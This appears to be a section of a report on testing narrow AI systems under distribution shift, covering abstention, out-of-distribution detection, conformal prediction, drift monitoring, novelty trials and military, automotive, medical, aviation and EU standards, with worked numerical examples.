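A system that can recognise its weak spots may still be useful if it passes those cases to a person. Suppose the buyer, whose scenes are 70% snow, adds a filter that rejects 80% of snow scenes and 5% of desert scenes. The detector then answers

$$0.7\times 0.20 + 0.3\times 0.95 = 42.5\%$$

of all cases. If the filter can't tell easy snow scenes from hard ones, the detector's accuracy on the cases it answers is

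$$\frac{0.14\times 0.40 + 0.285\times 0.95}{0.425}\approx 77\%$$

That is much better than 56.5%, but people now have to handle 57.5% of the cases. Testers can vary how strict the filter is and plot the error rate against the share of cases answered. The table gives points on such a curve, again with invented filters.

| Snow scenes rejected | Desert scenes rejected | Cases answered | Error on answered cases |
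|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 43.5% |
| 50% | 1% | 65% | 35% |
| 80% | 5% | 42.5% | 23% |
| 95% | 20% | 27.5% | 12% |
| 100% | 0% | 30% | 5% |

The last row gives the results for a perfect filter. Comparing the other rows with it shows how much of the remaining error comes from the filter and how much from the detector's mistakes in the desert.

The curve also depends on the mix of cases. On the developers' images, the filter in the third row would let the detector answer 87.5% of cases with an error of 6%. A buyer who planned staffing from those figures would have to handle more than four times as many cases as expected. Cases can also arrive together, as they did for Waymo's remote assistants during the San Francisco power cut, which an average over many days won't show.

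### How well out-of-distribution detectors work

The filter in this example is an *out-of-distribution detector*, a program meant to recognise inputs unlike the training data. Researchers often test such a detector by setting its threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs, then measuring the percentage of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts. The invented filter accepts 20% of them, and a lower percentage is better.

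Real detectors often do much worse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 image classifiers with common detectors that rely on the classifier's own uncertainty. On average, the detectors accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images. If the buyer's filter accepted 60% of snow scenes, the vehicle detector would answer 70.5% of cases and get 62% of those right, barely better than with no filter. This calculation is only an illustration, because the paper mostly tested new kinds of object, not familiar objects in new weather.

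Some researchers argue that methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs can fail for a basic reason. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns features that separate the two, and an aeroplane may have some of those features. The classifier can then label the aeroplane with high confidence and a blurry cat with low confidence. In one experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A detector that measured how far each image's features were from those of the training images had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance, because the network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs.

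The obvious remedies help only in part. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice. Training another network to be uncertain about a wide range of outside images lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. Larger models trained on more data did better, and Li and colleagues recommend such training. But even with the largest model they tested, there were some images that no detector using its features could tell apart.

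A detector's score on one dataset is also a poor guide to its score on another. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) compared seven detectors for models that match images with words. The detectors' ranking changed repeatedly across 17 datasets, and every detector did very badly on at least one. Even the detector with the best worst-case result accepted 89% of unfamiliar images on one dataset.

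A detector of unfamiliar images can consider how strongly an image matches its best label, and how much better it matches that label than the others. The usual confidence formula uses only the second kind of evidence, because it depends on differences between scores. On a dataset of bird species, a detector based on that formula accepted 23% of unfamiliar images, while one based on the raw score accepted 2%. On ImageNet, the formula-based detector did better. Combining both kinds of evidence with an existing detector reduced the average share of unfamiliar images accepted by about a quarter. A buyer still has to test any detector in the setting where it will be used.

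### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* makes a system return a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. The user first chooses an acceptable share of misses, $\alpha$, say 10%. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. Score how badly the system did on each, for example as $s_i = 1-p(y_i\mid x_i)$, where $p(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the confidence it gave to the true answer.
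3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and let $q$ be the one in place $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. With 99 examples and $\alpha=10\%$, this is the 90th.
4. For a new input, return every answer whose score is no higher than $q$.

If $C(X)$ is the set that the system returns for input $X$, the guarantee is

$$P(Y\in C(X)) \geq 1-\alpha$$

If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This works for any classifier, however bad, but a bad one will often return sets too large to be useful. For example, if the vehicle detector returns both "vehicle" and "no vehicle", the result doesn't show whether a vehicle is present.

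The proof requires the cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. Suppose the sets contain the right answer 95% of the time in the desert and 45% in snow. On the developers' mix, the coverage is exactly the promised 90%:

$$0.9\times 95\% + 0.1\times 45\% = 90\%$$

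For the buyer, whose scenes are 70% snow, it is 60%.

One remedy is to calculate a separate $q$ for snow. This restores the guarantee for snow images, but it requires labelled examples of them, and a detector this weak would often have to return both answers. Another remedy is to weight the examples by $Q(x)/P(x)$, as in the first section. This works only if the relation between images and labels stays the same. Neither remedy protects against an opponent who changes tactics after seeing the system.

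### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels from a new place are often slow or expensive to get, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy there from unlabelled cases. One method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar cases above it equals the system's accuracy on those cases. If the system is right on 90% of familiar cases, 90% of them will be above the threshold. If only 70% of the new cases are above it, the method predicts 70% accuracy on them.

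Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods in *ODP-Bench*, using 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured how well each method ranked the models by accuracy, and counted a rank correlation above 0.7 as a success.

| New data | Methods that succeeded, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Small photographs with artificial blur, noise and similar damage | 9 |
| Photographs with new backgrounds | 9 |
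| Tissue images from new hospitals | 2 |
| Wildlife photographs from new camera locations | 0 |
| The hardest group of patients in a set of chest X-rays | 1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods do well on artificial damage but generally fail on natural shifts. Their full results only partly fit this conclusion, because nine methods succeeded on new backgrounds and only two on one set of artificially damaged photographs. The methods failed more consistently on groups of people. One method assumes that a model is accurate if similar models agree with it, but models that have learned the same shortcut will agree on the same wrong answers. The method's scores had a correlation of 0.99 with actual accuracy on the damaged photographs but −0.53 on the chest X-rays, where it tended to rank worse models higher.

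*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes much of the unreliability of performance estimates to relying only on the model under test, whose predictions become biased after the data distribution shifts. Its method also uses evidence from a second, more broadly trained model, which should help if the two models make different mistakes.

Any of these methods should at least beat a naive baseline that always predicts the accuracy measured on familiar data, such as the one used in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025). For the vehicle detector in the snowy region, this baseline would predict 89.5% accuracy and be wrong by 33 percentage points.

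### Predicting success on new tasks

General-purpose models face such varied tasks that testers can't label examples of each. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a model would succeed on a question from what the question demands. They wrote 18 scales for rating questions, including scales for logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and how unusual the question is. The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and its ratings on a sample agreed well with people's.

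For each of 15 language models, they then trained a simple predictor on the ratings and on which questions the model had answered correctly. They tested each predictor on new questions from familiar tasks, on whole tasks withheld from training, and on whole benchmarks withheld from training. The table shows averages across the models.

| Questions | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
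| Withheld tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Withheld benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

An AUROC of 0.75 is far from perfect, but it is better than the 0.5 a model's average score would get, since an average can't rank questions. A fine-tuned language model that read the questions directly did as well on familiar tasks but lost more accuracy on withheld ones.

The scales also help explain results that look contradictory. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, scored 90.5% on one test of mathematical reasoning and 13.3% on another. The second test was much more demanding on several of the scales.

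Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint that most of the drop on withheld benchmarks came from models trained to reason step by step. They suggest that the benchmarks had too few questions hard enough to make those models fail. Today's models are much stronger, so the problem has probably become worse, and the scales will need harder questions. The test also used only questions with gradable answers, which leaves out the most open-ended work. The method should carry over to narrow systems more easily than the published scales. Developers of a vehicle detector, for example, would need different scales, perhaps for distance, viewing angle and snow cover.

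### Searching for failures

Testers can look for cases that a system gets wrong instead of sampling cases at random. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) describes DeepTest, a tool that alters the brightness, contrast, scale and rotation of images to produce difficult test cases. A slightly darker picture of a tank still shows a tank, so testers can reuse the original label.

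A search for failures can be much more thorough if it trains an opponent against the finished system, as the attack on KataGo did. Finding one failure proves that a weakness exists, but finding none proves much less. Readers can judge a search that found nothing only if testers report how much effort they put in and what the attacker could see of the system.

Developers can also train a system to resist the specific attacks in a test. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) therefore proposed scoring how well a system resists attacks it wasn't trained on. This test is fairer, but it still covers only the attacks its designers included.

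### Changing the rules of Monopoly

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-World Novelty) tested how systems react when the world changes. When DARPA (2019) announced it, programme manager Ted Senator said, "Imagine if the rules for chess were changed mid-game." The programme began in November 2019 and was due to run until 2023, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020).

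*NovPhy* (2023) gives the programme's definition of novelty as a situation that violates the stated or unstated assumptions in an agent's model of the world. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) lists eight types of novelty: new objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. Testers can use the list to check that they have tried more than one type.

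One test problem was the board game Monopoly. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes the test platform, which kept the simulator separate from agent development so that developers couldn't prepare for a particular change. Each trial had 100 games against three standard opponents. At some point the evaluators changed the game, for example by altering rents or rearranging the board, and kept the change for the remaining games.

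The evaluators tested whether an agent detected a change and compared how often it won before and after the change. A detection counted if the agent reported the change during the trial without an earlier false alarm. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, give the results for their agent, which did best on most measures.

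| Change | Trials in which the agent detected it | Games won | Games won by best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | 64% |
| New kinds of property or action, easy | 40% | 71% | 58% |
| New kinds of property or action, hard | 48% | 29% | 43% |
| Different rents or rates, medium | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Different rents or rates, hard | 75% | 62% | 46% |
| Rearranged board, hard | 32% | 82% | 68% |

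Four equally good players would each win 25% of games, so hard changes of the first kind removed nearly all of the agent's advantage. But the agent won more often than usual after some other changes, including hard rearrangements of the board that it usually failed to detect. An agent can therefore perform well after a change it doesn't detect, so testers need to measure both detection and win rate.

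The winning agent used a formula written by its programmers, rather than a trained neural network, to value a position. The formula used numbers such as current rents and dice odds, which the agent updated when it saw them change. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues argue that agents trained by reinforcement learning would need retraining even after a change in rents. Their formula worked much better with changes to quantities it already contained than with the hardest new kinds of property or action.

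Nobody knows how often each type of surprise occurs in the real world, so these percentages aren't estimates of how often an agent would cope there. In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) set out to match SAIL-ON's types of surprise with military situations so that the Navy could run similar tests. Testers would still have to imagine the surprises, but at least they wouldn't be the people who developed the system.

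### Silent trials, controlled trials and drift

Before staff rely on a system, testers can run it on live data and record its answers without showing them to anyone. This tests the real data feeds and the current mix of cases, and because the answers are hidden, they can't change the outcomes that testers use to score the system. Mass General Brigham tested Epic's second sepsis model this way. Testers can also use time stamps to check whether a warning would have come before the doctor acted.

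To learn what people will do with a system's answers, which a silent trial can't show, testers need a controlled trial that assigns the system at random to some patients, wards or crews. Such a trial can require many cases. Suppose 15% of sepsis patients die and a hospital hopes alerts will cut this to 13%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 4,700 sepsis patients in each group. The 2021 test in Michigan had 2,552 in total. Assigning whole wards usually takes even more patients, but it stops staff from using what they learn from alerts when they treat patients in the comparison group.

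Testing has to continue because the system, its users and the conditions can all change. Seif and colleagues, who include an official from the Pentagon's operational testing office, say the Pentagon's separate testing phases suit AI poorly because different organisations run them with different aims, which makes the results hard to combine. They argue for testing throughout development and after deployment.

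The simplest monitor of such *drift* compares recent accuracy with the expected level. Suppose a system is normally right 90% of the time and staff check 400 cases a week. Its weekly score will typically vary by about 1.5 points by chance, so the hospital might investigate any score more than three times that amount below normal, or under 85.5%. If accuracy fell to 85%, the first week's score would have about a 60% chance of triggering an investigation. If it fell to 88%, triggering one would take about 16 weeks on average. A threshold closer to 90% would catch small declines sooner but cause more false alarms.

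When labels arrive late, hospitals can monitor inputs such as patients' ages or the make of a scanner. This gives faster warnings, but some changes in inputs are harmless, and a change in how inputs relate to labels (concept shift) may not show up in the inputs at all. For planned changes, running the old and new versions side by side is safer, as ECMWF did before upgrading its weather models.

### Whether competence has an edge

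All these methods are easier to use if a system works well up to some limit and then clearly fails. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, argues that neural networks usually don't. Lohn altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkness and blocked-out squares, each at ten strengths. Five standard networks became less accurate as the damage increased, in most cases gradually but in some fairly suddenly.

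Speech recognition accuracy also varied with the test conditions. Deep Speech 2, a system from the 2010s, got 3% of words wrong on one set of recordings of clearly read text, and people got 5% wrong. On speech with Indian accents, the system got 23% wrong and people 22%. In real background noise, the system got 22% wrong and people 12%.

If accuracy declines gradually, the boundary of the operating domain is hard to place. Suppose the vehicle detector is right 95% of the time on bare ground and loses 5.5 percentage points for every 10% of the ground covered by snow. A buyer who needs 84% accuracy should stop using it at 20% snow cover. But if testers have 100 images at that level, the margin of error on the 84% is about 7 points, so the true limit could be from about 7% to 33% snow cover. A steeper decline would narrow that range.

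Lohn also argues that detecting unfamiliar inputs isn't enough, because some systems can't hand control to a person. A car without a steering wheel can't let a sleeping passenger take over. Its makers need to know how well it will drive in unfamiliar conditions and how often it will meet them. Lohn suggests defining levels of unfamiliarity, from near to very far, and setting a performance requirement for each.

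Later work by Zhou and colleagues partly supports this view. They found that language models' success declined smoothly as questions became more demanding, but they could measure the decline and use it to predict results on new tasks. Testers can therefore sometimes predict where a system will fail even when its performance declines gradually. To do so, they need a suitable scale of difficulty, and a narrow system may have a natural one. For FourCastNet the scale was air pressure, and meteorologists could easily have looked up the lowest value in its training data.

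Smooth averages can also hide sudden failures in individual cases. If the classification of each of Lohn's photographs changed from right to wrong at a different level of blur, average accuracy over 1,000 photographs would decline gradually even though each failure was abrupt. KataGo failed just as abruptly under ring attacks. A system that fails this way is still brittle for a user who faces one case at a time.

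Blur and noise are also among the easier shifts to study because testers can add them in measured amounts. They can't do that with a new hospital or an enemy's new camouflage. Lohn notes that an opponent will adapt to fool an algorithm, but snowfall won't. The argument that performance declines gradually is therefore strongest for natural damage to images and weakest where people respond to the system.

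### Which tests would have exposed the failures

Choosing the right test is easier after a failure than before it, so the table below makes the methods look somewhat more useful than they are in practice. None of these methods would have corrected the old database entry for the school in Minab, which apparently didn't come from a learned component.

| Method | Failure it could have exposed | What testers would have needed |
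|---|---|---|
| Separate scores for each condition | Maven's poor detection in jungle and snow | Labelled images from each type of terrain and weather |
| Withheld site | Epic's first sepsis model at new hospitals | Patient records from other health organisations |
| Withheld condition | FourCastNet's limit on storm strength | Enough computing power to retrain it without strong storms |
| Calibration in new conditions | The Air Force program's false 90% confidence | Labelled images from the new sensor and angle |
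| Abstention curve | Waymo's backlog of requests during the power cut | A simulated outage affecting many cars at once |
| Conformal prediction, checked by condition | Weather forecasts that were too mild on record-hot days | Forecast ranges, with a separate count of misses on those days |
| Out-of-distribution detector | Possibly the Air Force program's unfamiliar images | A detector already tested on changes of angle |
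| Search by an adversary | KataGo's ring weakness and the Marines in a cardboard box | Opponents free to adapt to the finished system |
| Hidden novelty | Cruise's response to a pedestrian under the car | Scenarios written by people outside the development team |
| Silent trial | Sepsis alerts that came after doctors had acted | Exact times of alerts and treatment orders |
| Controlled trial | Sepsis alerts that didn't speed up antibiotics | Patients or wards assigned at random |
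| Drift monitoring | Waymo's school-bus fault after a software update | A count of violations per stopped bus for each software release |

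## What official standards require

Developers can skip any of these tests unless a law or contract requires it. Five requirements would be especially useful to people who rely on narrow systems: a stated operating domain, tests outside the training conditions, independent assessment, a runtime monitor or other fallback, and checks after deployment. Most of the main standards include several of these, but the most detailed standards tend to be voluntary, and the binding ones often don't specify how much evidence is enough.

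### The Pentagon's testing guidebook

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government teams that test systems during development. It starts from the problem that nobody can test a learned system exhaustively. Suppose ten conditions, such as distance, light and viewing angle, each have ten settings. Testing every combination at one per second would take $10^{10}$ seconds, or about 317 years.

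Testers of ordinary weapons have the same problem, but they can test a few points and infer the results in between. An aircraft that flies well at 300 and 400 knots will almost certainly fly well at 350. Its behaviour does change abruptly near the speed of sound, but testers know from physics to expect that. No comparable theory predicts where a neural network's behaviour will change abruptly, so testers can't rule out bad results between two good ones. The guidebook warns that standard statistical test plans therefore make learned systems look more predictable than they are.

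It recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. For the worst case, testers should search for failures and use the result of each test to choose the next. Sometimes they can also use *formal methods* (mathematical proofs) to prove a limit on how large a model's errors can be.

The guidebook divides data checks into two parts. *Verification* covers whether the data are fit for training, meaning correctly labelled, plentiful enough and free from tampering, and *validation* covers whether they match the mission. A million correctly labelled desert photographs would pass verification but fail validation for a war in Norway. Test data that closely resemble the training data reveal little about new conditions, but if they are too different, the model may fail and testers learn little from it. The guidebook says few good measures exist of how well data match the conditions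 of use, so testers will often have to rely on expert judgement.

Testers should also check what the developers are rewarding. In the guidebook's example, the contract for a chemical-weapon detector pays for catching attacks. The developers then penalise missed attacks heavily in training, and the detector may give so many false alarms that soldiers can't use it.

For systems that still fail unacceptably, the guidebook describes *runtime assurance*, the approach behind the X-62A's safety trips. A decision module monitors the learned model and switches to a less capable but more dependable backup when the model appears unreliable. Testers then have to check the module, the switch and the backup as well as the model.

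For example, suppose a learned model fails in 100 of every 100,000 cases. The module catches 90 of those failures, and the backup fails in 5% of the cases it receives. That leaves 10 missed failures and about 5 backup failures, down from 100. But suppose the module also switches unnecessarily in 1% of the other 99,900 cases. The backup then fails in about 50 of those, which raises the total to about 64 failures, most of them caused by false alarms.

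The guidebook recommends involving testers before developers choose a model or finish collecting data, because mistakes at that stage are expensive to fix later. It also says contracts should guarantee the government access to the data. It recommends monitoring fielded systems continuously and intervening when performance falls below set levels, so the Pentagon would have to keep test teams that it might otherwise disband.

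This guidance is good and covers all five requirements, but it is only advisory. According to the Department of Defense testing office's web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, formally approved policy is "not yet available".

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* sets the binding rules for autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

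Under the 2023 version, such weapons generally need two reviews by senior officials. The first comes before formal development. The guidebook lists what the officials must verify:

- Commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force.
- The weapon finishes its attack within the time the commander intended, or else stops or asks for new orders.
- The design and the plan for using the weapon account for the risk to people and things that aren't targets.
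- The test plans cover realistic conditions, including possible interference by an enemy.

In the second review, before fielding, officials must confirm that the testing was adequate and complete, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The directive also requires new testing after a weapon changes, including through learning.

These clauses deal with opponents who adapt more strongly than most civilian rules do, but they set no minimum accuracy. Testing has to be sufficient given the possible consequences of a mistaken attack, and the Pentagon decides what is sufficient.

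Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected usually don't need these reviews, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report each waiver to the defence committees within 30 days, including the reasons for it and its expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

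On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. It also called for standard test methods within 120 days. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This definition is demanding, but the memorandum doesn't set the level a system has to maintain.

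### Who does the testing

In *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies committee found that the Air Force's AI tests were largely "ad hoc and bespoke", with each project making up its own. The projects it reviewed had mostly followed sound commercial practice, so the tests weren't necessarily bad. But one team's methods didn't carry over to the next, and the Air Force lacked common policies, test facilities and a corps of AI experts. The committee recommended appointing a senior official with authority over AI testing across the service, and testing each system throughout its life.

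Since then the Pentagon has gained written guidance, but it has fewer people who can apply it. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation roughly in half, according to War on the Rocks. This office oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions, independently of the programmes that buy them. It has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

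A smaller office that promotes responsible use of AI is also short of people. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the smaller office had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April, and that the council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

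The GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, when such answers are less worrying. The ten are also a small share of the 378 uses of AI that officials had counted by February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Even if they were a random sample, the share of all projects whose officials didn't know about monitoring could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

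Congress and the Pentagon are also deciding who will test autonomous systems. Both armed services committees' versions of the 2026 defence bill called for teams to oversee and assess AI models, according to INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. In September 2026 Hegseth began preparing to create a new command for autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a Senate proposal would give a similar command its own authority over operational testing. That command's testers would know the equipment well, but they would work for the organisation that wants to field it.

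### The argument over speed

The January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department has also been officially called since September 2025, treats slow adoption as the greater danger. It creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers", alongside contracting and hiring. It also tells officials to arrange for the forces to get the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of public release.

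The board can't waive operational testing that Congress requires by law, such as testing of major weapons programmes. But the guidebook isn't law, and neither is most of Directive 3000.09. The 30-day goal is for general-purpose models, so it doesn't directly set a deadline for a new tank detector.

There is a good case for moving faster. The expected time for a major weapons programme to deliver a first usable version averages about 12 years, according to GAO figures in *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). A security authorisation for a single piece of software can take 12 to 18 months, and its developer may have replaced it several times by then. Old software can also get people killed. Hegseth said barriers to testing, data sharing and contracting were now "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers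 to Efficient AI Development*.

The strategy also asserts that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It doesn't estimate either risk, and which is greater surely depends on the system, since a poor target recommendation can kill a family while a poor summary of a supply report wastes a few minutes.

War on the Rocks, which supports removing many of the old barriers, argues that the Pentagon lacks the staff, computing power and test methods to evaluate models at this pace. It also argues that rushed testing could slow adoption, because soldiers avoid tools they don't trust. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that "responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI."

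As a rough calculation, suppose testers check 100 target recommendations a day for 30 days and find no mistakes in the 3,000. By the $3/n$ rule, the true error rate could still be 0.1%. At the Army's hoped-for rate of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, that would be one mistake an hour. More testers could check more cases in the same 30 days, so the staff cuts make the deadline harder to defend. Cutting the wait for paperwork, rather than the tests, would save time without losing any of this evidence.

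### Safety cases for cars

Carmakers have more published standards to follow. UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, written mainly by Philip Koopman. To meet it, a developer must write a safety case, which starts with the claim that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use, breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

The claim that a driverless car will stay stopped for a school bus that is loading children depends on at least three others: the car recognises the bus and its signals, the planning software keeps the car still, and a remote assistant gives the right answer if the car asks for help. If each held 99.9% of the time independently, a car that needed all three would still pass about 3 buses in every 1,000. Writing the argument out also shows which claims lack support. A fix that covers only the planning software leaves the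 third claim unsupported, and an assistant's wrong answer let a Waymo car pass a bus in January 2026.

UL 4600 contains long lists of hazards to consider, which makes it harder to leave out an awkward one. It also requires *safety performance indicators*, measurements taken in service that show whether a safety claim is failing, such as violations per 1,000 stopped buses. An independent assessor must review the safety case but can work for the same company. The standard sets no maximum crash rate, so the quality of a safety case depends on its evidence and its reviewer.

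ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, Uber's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, but the software couldn't correctly identify her. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a dead sensor. ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Under the standard, engineers should make the known hazards safe and search for unknown ones through varied driving and simulation, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

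Nobody can count unknown hazards, but there is a way to estimate how often new situations will appear. If a fleet has driven $n$ miles and met $f_1$ kinds of situation exactly once, the chance of meeting a new kind in the next mile is roughly

$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

By the Good–Turing estimate, engineers whose fleet has met 20 kinds of surprise exactly once each in a million miles should expect a new kind about every 50,000 miles. ISO 21448 doesn't prescribe this formula. The formula assumes that the fleet keeps driving in the same conditions, and it doesn't predict what the next surprise will be or how dangerous it will be.

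ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both ISO standards to AI components. It covers safety requirements for training data, an argument that the trained component meets its requirements, and monitoring of the component in use. All of these documents are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

United Nations vehicle regulations are binding in the countries that apply them, including Japan and the members of the European Union. Regulation 157 covers systems that take over driving on motorways and similar roads. A government authority must approve the system. The system must give the driver enough time to take back control, and must bring the car to a safe stop if the driver doesn't respond. The regulation's performance criteria are unusually specific. For a car that cuts in ahead, its guidance compares the system with an attentive driver who takes 0.4 seconds to notice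 the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 kilometres per hour, that driver would travel about 19 metres before braking.

In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation for automated driving and sent it to its parent body for a final vote. The draft combines tests with a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, and reporting on cars in service.

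In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards instead of getting UN approvals. None of these standards requires a safety case for driverless software, though Waymo writes safety cases anyway. Federal regulators can order a recall when they find a safety defect.

### Which medical software gets reviewed

In the United States, most medical software that counts as a device needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The usual route is *clearance*, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Independent FDA reviewers examine the intended use and the test results, but showing equivalence doesn't always require a trial in patients or a test at many new hospitals.

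A learned system may need updates, and a significant change normally requires a new submission. Since December 2022, the law has let a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its original application. The plan lists the future changes, how the manufacturer will test each one, and what could go wrong. For example, it might allow retraining on data from a hospital's own patients if the new version reaches an AUROC of 0.80 on 5,000 patients withheld from training. The manufacturer can then make changes within the plan without a new submission. This suits narrow systems well because it makes developers set the pass mark before they see the results.

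Many hospital prediction tools never reach the FDA, for several reasons:

- A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can independently review the basis for its advice.
- The same law exempts administrative software, such as programs for scheduling and billing.
- Hospitals that build models for their own patients generally don't submit them.
- The FDA often doesn't act against software that its own guidance would cover.

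Sepsis alerts show how unclear the boundary is between software the FDA regulates and software it doesn't. FDA guidance from 2022 listed software that detects life-threatening conditions such as sepsis and alerts staff as an example of a device. Yet Epic's first sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals without clearance. In April 2024 the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, a far less widely used product from Prenosis, as the first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance and widened the range of advisory software that it leaves unregulated.

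Since January 2025, a different federal rule has required suppliers of certified health record software to give hospitals details of the prediction tools they supply, including how the tools were validated. The rule doesn't require suppliers to run an external test, but it lets hospitals see if there was none. In December 2025, the health department proposed dropping this requirement.

### Learning assurance for aircraft

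Aviation engineers traditionally trace every line of safety-critical code to a written requirement. They can't do this with a neural network, because no single parameter corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise the runway". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore developed *learning assurance*, which applies similar discipline to the data and the training process.

For example, the developers of a camera system that recognises runways first define its operating domain, say by distance, approach angle, light and visibility. Then they check whether the data cover it. If each condition has five ranges, there are 625 combinations. A set of 50,000 images would average 80 per combination but could still have none for a steep approach in fog at dusk. The developers must fill such gaps or narrow the domain.

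They then train the model, test it on data not used in training, and show that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output. They test it again on the aircraft's own computer, since converting a model to run on different hardware can change its output. Someone else checks that the data and training steps were done properly. EASA's guidance also calls for monitoring in service, and it focuses on models that stop learning before use, so that the model in service is the same one that passed the tests.

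EASA's approach ties evidence to a stated domain more closely than the others here. EASA published its main guidance in 2024 and proposed more formal specifications in November 2025, but neither is binding yet. Aircraft still need certification by law, so an applicant that ignored the guidance would have to persuade EASA some other way.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is broader than these sector rules. It requires "high-risk" systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Developers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions, use data that suit the place and people the system is for, and monitor the system after sale. They must also make it as resilient as possible to errors, which they can do with backup or fail-safe plans.

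The Act doesn't define "appropriate" with a number, understandably, since no single figure would suit both a welfare model and a heart monitor. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, but their slow progress was one reason for postponing the duties. The duties were due to apply in August 2026 for systems that the Act lists by use, including those that decide who gets welfare benefits, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

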